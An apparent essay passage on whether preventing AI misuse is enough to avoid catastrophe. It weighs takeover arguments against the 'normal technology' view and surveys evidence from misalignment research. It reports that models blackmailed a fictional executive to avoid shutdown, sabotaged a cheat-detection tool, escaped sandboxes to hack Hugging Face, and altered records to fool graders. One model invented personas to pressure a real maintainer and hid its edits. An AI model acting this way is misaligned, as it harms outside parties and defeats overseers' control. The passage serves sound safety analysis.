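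Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say there is a credible argument, given current research, that misaligned AGI would try to take over, but that establishing this would take extensive empirical evidence. They also accept that a misaligned system might pose a comparatively low risk of takeover if it is guided by habits or has closed-ended goals.

They have a fallback argument that does not rely on instrumental convergence. Suppose humanity learned that superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth with the power to enslave or destroy everyone, and that every theory about what they wanted was flawed. Most people would not be reassured that the aliens might come in peace. Humans need quite specific conditions to flourish, so most goals a very powerful newcomer could have would be bad for them. This is a good reason not to create such a newcomer without understanding it. However, the argument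 does not give a probability of catastrophe, and it assumes the aliens' power from the start, just as premise 1 assumes the AI's power.

#### Whether the risk is "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today could reveal whether it will happen.

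The distinction is useful, but it doesn't support the view that preventing misuse is enough. While the 2 per cent figure stood, it would have been foolish to treat the asteroid as harmless just because later measurements might show that it was. Bostrom took a similar view of the first atomic test. In the AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, Scott Alexander disputes the idea that speculative risks can be put in a separate category and given low priority. If research could settle the question, that seems a reason to do it soon.

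### Whether well-meaning developers will lose control

Premise 1 is a prediction, and the people building AI provide some of the evidence for it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that his two former employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

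Prospect's article is sceptical of such warnings. It criticises journalists for accepting them because of who was speaking, and argues that the industry cultivates a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. That is a fair reason to distrust the numbers, since building a technology doesn't give anyone special foresight about its effects. But premise 1 is partly about what developers are willing to do, which they are better placed to know. If people keep working on a technology they think might kill everyone, then good intentions and even fear are not enough to stop them from deploying it.

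#### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject premise 1. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and remained under human control. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use those products, and the wider social changes that make them worthwhile. Each step can happen only so fast. Electric generators were widespread for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around electric power. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when about 40 per cent of American adults had used it but it was used in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

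If adoption takes decades, institutions have time to notice problems and respond. Organisations also tend to demand proof of reliability before they hand over an important decision, and in fields such as medicine the law requires it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but a capable system can overpower people only if it acquires power, and they think people can prevent that with methods engineers already know. These include audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, and limiting each program's access to what its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to control AI in these ways, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among developers of self-driving cars,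 for example, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

If they are right, a developer's misaligned system would be a defective product with limited access to the world, and someone would notice and fix it, so Premise 2 could be true without anything terrible happening. However, the essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission here, because a defence ministry that fears a rival has unusually strong reasons to hand control to AI quickly, even if it sincerely wants only to protect people.

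#### What has happened since April 2025

The predictions about slow adoption are difficult to judge, partly because the two sides disagree even about the present. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people who have access to AI do not necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on a given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures support their view, but they are old for such a fast-changing field. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the major effects to take decades.

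Slow early adoption might not be much evidence about AI's eventual effects, since an epidemic also grows gradually at first. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI must therefore be continuous with earlier technologies.

The essay's claims about control have needed more revision. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control in several incidents, they described control as an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they say that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI would improve in areas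 such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

The last of these admissions matters most for premise 1. Slow adoption protects people from a system that can't be used until hospitals and banks trust it. But customers' caution offers no protection when a developer runs a powerful agent on its own computers with some route to the internet, because the developer is already using it.

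Narayanan and Kapoor still defend their framework. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the most prominent incident, and that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm when the incidents became public. They take this as support for their view that problems will become visible while they are still small. They also think companies would achieve more by spending additional money on control instead of alignment. This could all be true of the systems of 2026. But the problem of deceptive alignment concerns a later system that is good at hiding its tracks, and the failures of clumsy early agents can't show that later ones will be clumsy too. The early failures do give developers a chance to prepare.

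The guide names one development that would make its argument more likely to be wrong: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Even then, the guide doubts that superintelligence would follow, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly in the outside world. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained as of August 2026 that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Wang says that forthcoming models could automate it. In *AI #195*, an AI newsletter from late 2026, Zvi writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they also might not.

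Informed people disagree so widely that nobody can treat premise 1 as established, and its "will" is too strong. "May" would be easier to defend, and it is enough for the case against the elimination reading.

### Whether recklessness should count as misuse

Premise 4 is not true of every measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model, at the points where an attack would do its damage. A filter that catches fraudulent emails works whether a person or an AI wrote them, and a power station well protected against human hackers is also harder for a misaligned AI to break into. They therefore expect the same defences to reduce the risks from both misuse and misalignment.

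The premise does hold for measures that work by finding, deterring or refusing people who mean harm. If everyone wished humanity well, background checks on customers would catch nobody. A shared defence would also have to withstand an attacker more capable than any human criminal, possibly one that its owners had already let inside. Strong security and filters could lower *r*, but relying on them to bring it to zero would be optimistic.

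Someone could also defend the claim that preventing misuse is enough by widening "misuse" to include recklessness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly do this when they warn, in discussing misuse, that an aligned AGI would pursue bad outcomes if the people it served had "thoughtless or even malicious goals". The Center on Long-Term Risk goes further and includes reckless deployment. On this wider definition, a company that skips its safety tests to beat a competitor is misusing AI, so preventing misuse includes stopping it.

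The wider definition has some merit. Many security specialists blamed the incidents of 2026 on negligence, and Krueger would probably also blame negligence for most disasters that AI companies are likely to cause. If every loss of control came from carelessness, a policy that prevented both malice and carelessness would be enough.

But a careful developer can also be wrong. She might have no competitor to beat, run every test that researchers know of, ask outside experts to repeat them, and release nothing until they agree. Suppose one in five of the systems she might release has a dangerous hidden aim, and her tests catch 95 per cent of these while passing every sound system. Out of 500 candidates, 100 would be dangerous, and her tests would miss 5 of them. She would therefore approve 405 systems, of which a little over 1 per cent would be dangerous. If ten equally careful developers each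 released one approved system, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that at least one was dangerous.

These numbers are invented, and a dangerous system might never get the chance to do much harm. But a real developer would be worse off in one respect, because she would not know what share of dangerous systems her tests missed. Nobody can count the hidden aims that every known test has failed to find. She might believe, with good reason, that her system was safe and still cause a catastrophe.

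Someone could call this misuse only by arguing that she was reckless to release the system at all. By that standard, releasing any sufficiently powerful system is misuse until someone shows that it has the aims its developer intended. Preventing misuse would then be enough, but only because it would include solving the alignment problem or never building such systems.

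## Evidence that AI systems act against their deployers' intentions

Of the four premises, the second is the easiest to test. To find out whether wanting a good outcome makes an AI system pursue it, researchers can give a system a harmless job and look for harm that nobody requested. By 2025 they had found such harm in artificial settings. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that agents in their own tests had attacked real organisations or tried to deceive real people. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own over many steps.)

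Nobody running these systems wanted the harm, so none of it was misuse. It is harder to tell misalignment from a mistake, because that depends on whether the system knew its deployer would not want what it was doing.

### Experiments

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm, along with a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Nobody had suggested blackmail, and an explicit instruction against it made it less common but did not stop it.

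*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that behaviour such as blackmail by AI systems "emerged not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". If that is right, the blackmail was misalignment rather than a mistake. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way out and most other options were closed, so the 96 per cent rate can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone at work. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only about 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This is evidence against the objection that the models were only playing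 along with a story, since a model doing that would presumably blackmail more often when it thought it was in a test. The difference also suggests that tests may make a model look safer than it is, if the model can recognise them.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. Nobody had trained it to say this, and the original model gave almost no misaligned answers. The effect nearly vanished when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind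 of assistant that deceives its users and applied it to other subjects.

Later work has confirmed the effect and found it broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that some questions draw out far worse answers than others. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. They also found that a model's internal activity when it reads a question, measured before the narrow training, helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. The unevenness therefore seems to come partly from the original model.

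Companies train models on some tasks where cheating earns a high score, which can unintentionally teach the models to misbehave. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of runs.

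Ordinary training on human feedback made this model behave well in conversation but left some of the misbehaviour in longer, more independent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Nobody had instructed the model to sabotage anything, though the researchers had helped it learn to cheat by describing the cheats and choosing vulnerable tasks. Agents at OpenAI learned to cheat without that help.

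### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. The two relevant models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, never intended for release, that had been trained to be unusually persistent. The test, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 tasks in which an agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to the models its customers use. It meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but hundreds of agents contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

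There were warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It spent a long time looking for a way around the block, and tried and failed to break through the internal service that supplied it with software. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the same service asking any other agent that had the missing file to upload it. OpenAI had not intended either task to be impossible. These small episodes are in one way better evidence than the attack, because OpenAI had not given either agent a hacking task.

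On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the damaged system offline, closed some of the gaps and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then used a message board that one of them had improvised. Between 8 July and the end of 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others, and some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gain information for the group. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI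 models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Most of this began with tasks that probably had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaw, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

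The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

#### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning and found that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. This contradicts what Fortune (2026) had reported in late July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right that it had no wish to do damage. Agents also did extensive research into altering the records of their own work, and succeeded in places,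 on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

This is misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it, because the agents knew that their deployer had not asked for what they were doing and tried to hide some of it from the deployer's scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company's technical report adds that the circumstances were rare and unexpected. It also says that the agents sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, but that OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

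OpenAI's explanation for this behaviour is close to the one MacDiarmid and colleagues would give. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of cheating, and probing of systems the agents had no legitimate reason to access, had become more common as training went on. The agents had learned what the score rewarded, like the boat that circled the same three targets. OpenAI had tried for years to prevent such cheating, and says it had patched the vast majority of the cases it knew about.

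The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. They warn that the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

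### Anthropic's three incidents

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, in six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. In each of the six, Claude had to find a hidden flag by breaking into a fictional company. Claude was told in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

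Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted a measurement. It told Claude to attack something and set no limits on where to look for the flag, so Claude did not clearly exceed its instructions. The main question is what each model did when the evidence began to suggest that its targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
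- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it ended the attack without being told to.

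The research model's break-in looks like a mistake, because its deployer had given it false information and it stopped once it learned the truth. The Mythos 5 case is also mostly a mistake, but the model held on to its false belief partly by explaining away good evidence that the belief was wrong. Anthropic itself says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to misalignment. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed that attacking the real company was part of the challenge. If it sincerely believed this, the later stages were also a mistake. But Anthropic first describes this reasoning in two of the four runs and only later extends it to every run that continued, so the other two are less clear. Even with that belief, a person who realised during a training exercise that the target was real would probably stop and ask.

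Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It is encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases that were not a controlled comparison. It had turned off its usual classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and says they would have blocked the behaviour in a released model. The models did have their normal safety training.

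### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. Its *Incident Report* describes tests that went wrong between 25 and 28 July. AISI had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

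In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

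The way the test was set up partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI also had not told the agents not to manipulate people, because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

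This was misalignment if Mythos 5 knew that the people were real, and a serious mistake if it did not. AISI has not been able to establish when the agent understood this, and its evidence is mixed. That the agent covered its tracks does not prove that it knew, because an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise would also have had reason to deceive him. The OpenAI case is clearer because the agents there were trying to fool the deployer's own scorer, which was certainly not part of their exercise.

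The rates in these incidents vary too much to apply to ordinary use. Anthropic found one bad run in about 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. A hard task, an open connection and a particular model can apparently make a very rare event fairly common.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

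All these agents had been assigned hacking tests, except the ones given OpenAI's training tasks in May. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but decided in late September not to.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It performed worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name those evaluations.

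The problem seems to have come with an improvement that customers would have wanted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model was less likely than before to leave a task unfinished, but it was also more willing to continue without permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had noticed something similar in July, when agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

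The decision is evidence for both sides. OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its instructions and had known since July what could happen if it didn't, but the new model did this less well than the previous version. That supports premise 2, although outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were without the test results. On the other hand, OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release and the company gave up a planned product because of it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a careful company to do.

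Alignment also doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI had described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. If that was accurate, the next version lost some of the gain, and OpenAI did not yet know why when it shelved that version.

### Reasons for discounting the evidence

Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings, as sceptics can fairly point out. The 2025 experiments used fictional companies or models that researchers had deliberately altered. The most serious incidents happened in hacking tests, where the models were asked to break into systems and developers had removed protections that ordinary customers get. OpenAI later tested the effect of those protections. In preliminary experiments, using the set-up from its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside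 an ExploitGym task more than a hundredfold. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's figures about its own products, but a large effect is plausible because much of the change consisted of giving the models clearer instructions.

The damage was also limited. Hugging Face suffered a serious break-in, and the security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package lost control of some passwords, but nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

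In an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be very low, but not negligible. That rating is compatible with the incidents of 2026, because a model can cheat on tests fairly often and still lack the ability or inclination to cause a catastrophe. However, the rating applied to a 2025 model, and Anthropic made it months before the incidents.

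Outsiders have had little opportunity to check such assessments. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees would have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff and would be able to publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions.

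The sceptical points are good reasons to doubt that everyday AI products will soon act against their users. They weaken premise 2 much less, because it concerns whether a developer's wishes are enough. If a model stays within bounds only when somebody adds the right instructions, filters and reviewers, then its behaviour depends on those safeguards and on the developer knowing that they are necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are among the most experienced organisations at testing AI, and all three were surprised. In OpenAI's case, the agents also recognised that they were going beyond their task, so better information about the developer's wishes might not have stopped them.

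### From cheating on a test to catastrophe

Premise 3 is about existential catastrophe, and nothing that happened in 2026 came close to one. The aims were also small. The actions of OpenAI's agents were directed at a passing score, and activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended. Their behaviour can be explained without supposing that they had any plan for the world beyond the test. That fits Sharadin's objection, since a system with a limited task may have no use for unlimited power.

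The agents' behaviour resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale. Across hundreds of different tasks, agents found internet access, passwords, control of other computers and the help of other agents useful, though none of these was the aim of any task. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because these agents had been put to work as hackers, and gaining access is what hackers do. The spreadsheet agent in May better supports the view that the pattern is general, but its attempt failed.

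The incidents are also mixed evidence on whether people would notice in time. AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been targeting outsiders for up to three days. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April but was discovered only in July, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of that month had noticed nothing. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. However, OpenAI's agents were open about their deceptions in their written reasoning, which made it much easier for investigators to work out what had happened. Investigators would lose that advantage with a system that concealed its reasoning.

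An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That is a prediction about later systems, so these agents' behaviour cannot confirm or refute it, but some of what it depends on could be tested. METR wants independent investigators to find out, after incidents like these, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, it also wants them to ask whether the agent would have been willing to do something even more severe in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

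## What measures against misuse leave uncovered, and where the two aims conflict

Most measures against misuse are designed for cases where a responsible organisation runs the AI and somebody else wants to abuse it. For example, a developer trains its model not to tell users how to make nerve gas. This works if the developer is honest and the model turned out as intended, but it does much less if the developer or a government has bad aims, or if everyone means well but the system doesn't do what they want.

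*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain of events. Someone gets an AI model and anything else the plan requires, such as the ingredients of a toxin, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Measures can act at each stage, but restrictions on AI models also block legitimate uses. At the time, for example, the image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell therefore support restricting what models can do, or who can use them, only when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and the restrictions can target the misuse fairly precisely.

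### Six measures and whom they would stop

The measures in the table come from Shah and colleagues and from Anderljung and Hazell. The last three columns are inferences from how each measure works. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run or retrain the model.

| Measure | Intended target | If that person is the developer | If it is a government | If the problem is the AI system itself |
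|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | A user who asks for help with something harmful | Little effect, because the developer can train the refusals away | Can hold back a government that is only a customer, but a government with its own model chooses what it refuses | Little effect, because a system with its own aims doesn't need a harmful request |
| Vetting users | Known criminals, terrorists and fraudsters | No effect | Can exclude foreign agencies, but the developer's own government will probably pass | No effect, because a trustworthy customer can still run a misaligned system |
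| Monitoring use | A user who keeps looking for dangerous help | No effect unless outsiders do the monitoring | Can expose foreign agencies, but not work on networks that the developer can't see | Useful if it covers the system's own actions, including during the developer's tests |
| Securing the weights | Thieves, spies and disloyal staff | Can stop a single employee, but not the company's leaders | Can stop foreign spies, but not a government that can order the company to hand the model over | Makes it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere |
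| Limiting release | People who would download the model and remove its safeguards | No effect, and it increases the developer's advantage over everyone else | Keeps the model from some governments, but leaves others with only a few companies to put pressure on | Reduces the number of places where the system runs, but does not cover training and testing |
| Hardening society's defences | Anyone who attacks from outside, such as a hacker | Helps against attacks, but not against abuse of access the developer already has | Helps against foreign attacks, but a government can get round defences it runs itself | Helps unless the system is more capable than the defences can handle |

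Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that GPT-4 refused some requests even from its own designers. But they call this situation unstable, because it depends on the designers' good will or on someone tightly controlling them. They want routine safety tests to consider misuse by designers and by people who steal a model, as well as by ordinary users.

Governments can misuse AI, but they also impose some of the measures against misuse. Anderljung and Hazell report that the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 partly to prevent their use in domestic surveillance and human rights abuses. Such controls may slow a foreign government, but they don't restrain the government that imposes them. A developer can refuse its own government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but only if the law and the developer's finances allow it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that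 a malevolent government could also coerce a company's designers into retraining a model for its purposes.

The usual way of testing these measures has a similar limit. Shah and colleagues describe teams that try to misuse a model, with advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to see how much harm a determined outsider could do. If the team fails, that is good evidence that outsiders would fail too, but not much evidence about what the model might do when nobody is trying to misuse it. A developer can also argue that a model is safe because tests show that it lacks dangerous abilities. Provided the model showed its full ability in the tests, this argument covers misalignment as well, since a model that can't design a weapon for a terrorist can't design one for itself.

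### Where the same measures serve both aims

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the intended aims. The second is to prevent severe harm even if that training fails, by treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security. A bank can limit what each clerk may do and check large transfers without knowing which clerk is dishonest. Similarly, a developer can limit an AI system's access to other computers and monitor its actions without knowing whether its aims are good.

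Much of this overlaps with work against misuse. Limiting how many people and programs can reach the weights makes it harder for a spy to steal them and for the system to send a copy of itself elsewhere. The two dangers can also occur together, as in an example from Shah and colleagues in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it get its weights out of the company. Good security could stop both the person and the system.

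The overlap is smaller for monitoring because it depends on what the monitor is designed to detect. A filter for users asking about bioweapons won't detect an agent that was given a harmless assignment and has started breaking into another company. In the incidents of 2026, the testers had also switched off some of the usual filters. Measures designed for customers can easily be missing in the laboratory, where the most capable systems run first.

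Shah and colleagues warn that training a system to avoid setting off a monitor may teach it to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. They add that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities exceed its supervisor's, so they plan to have other AI systems do much of it.

Security and monitoring could therefore lower *r*, the existential risk that would remain without misuse. But they are a second line of defence, and would have to hold against any system that developers failed to align. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable.

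### An obedient system in a tyrant's hands

Learning to align AI would protect the world from misaligned systems, but it would also give a tyrant an obedient one. Suppose he asks an AI system which of his officers are likely to plot against him. A misaligned system might give him a false list to further its own goals, and might eventually take power from him and everyone else. A perfectly obedient system would give him an accurate list and plan the arrests without warning the officers.

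Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an *AGI alignment dilemma*. A misaligned AGI that could overpower humanity may do so, while an aligned one would give that power to the people who direct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could be trusted with it. Sharing access among several people might not help, because any one of them could try to use the system to subjugate the rest.

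*Aligned AI still poses terrible risk*, a short note from 2023, points out that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values could create a bioweapon. Alignment alone would prevent this only if people with good values kept control of every sufficiently powerful AI. That would require stopping such AI from spreading, which the note describes as hard.

Both halves of the dilemma assume an AGI powerful enough to dominate everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that anyone who believes a misaligned AGI could do this should also believe that a group in control of an aligned one could. People who expect AI to remain a normal technology can reject both halves, but it would be inconsistent to call an AI takeover science fiction and then worry that a dictator will use the same AI to take over the world without human help.

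### Why it is a tradeoff

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment. On this definition, a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so it will also serve operators who want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that the danger is real, but they don't think a definition can establish it. They describe a tradeoff in which more alignment tends to reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of misuse, by amounts that could vary and that researchers would have to find out. This is weaker than a strict dilemma, in which every way of escaping one catastrophe would lead to the other.

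Alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough that it never tries to disempower humanity, but not well enough to carry out a tyrant's long and complicated plan. That would be the best outcome for anyone worried about both misuse and AI takeover. In the worst case, a system could be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still have aims that lead it to take power later.

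If an AI system's alignment target is one ruler, nothing in its goals protects anybody else. If the target is everyone whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders for the system to disregard, and Friederich's argument from the definition no longer works. But somebody would still have to decide how the system should weigh conflicting interests, and whoever controls the model can use the same training techniques to replace a wide target with a narrower one.

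Alignment can be dynamic, meaning that it follows later changes in people's goals, or static, meaning that it does not. A tyrant improvising a coup needs a system with dynamic alignment because he has to change his instructions as events develop. A system with static alignment might share his goals at first but later work against his new ones. This makes it less useful for misuse, but a well-meaning government would have the same problem, as with the system trained to keep electricity cheap.

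### Techniques that could help the wrong people

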